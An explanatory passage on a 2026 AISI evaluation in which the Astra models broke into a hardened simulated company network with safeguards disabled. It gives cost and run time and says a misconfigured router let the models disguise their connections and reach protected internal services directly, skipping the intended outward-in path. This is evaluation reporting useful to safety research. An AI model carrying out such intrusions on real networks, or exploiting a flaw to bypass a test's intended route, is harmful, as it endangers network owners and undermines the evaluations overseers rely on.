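Test conditions matter just as much when nobody has optimized a prompt. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes having models attack a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

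The institute disclosed much of what a reader needs to interpret this result. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only an objective, to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, a more useful figure than the five hours in Constantin's headline. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no staff or AI responding to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

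AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They were supposed to break into the outward-facing computers first and work inward, but the fault let them reach the protected internal services directly. The result is still good evidence that the models can defeat hardened internal systems, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial control because, if it faced the same router, the extra access was not enough to succeed without the newer models' abilities. Rerunning the Astra models with the router fixed would show whether they needed that access.
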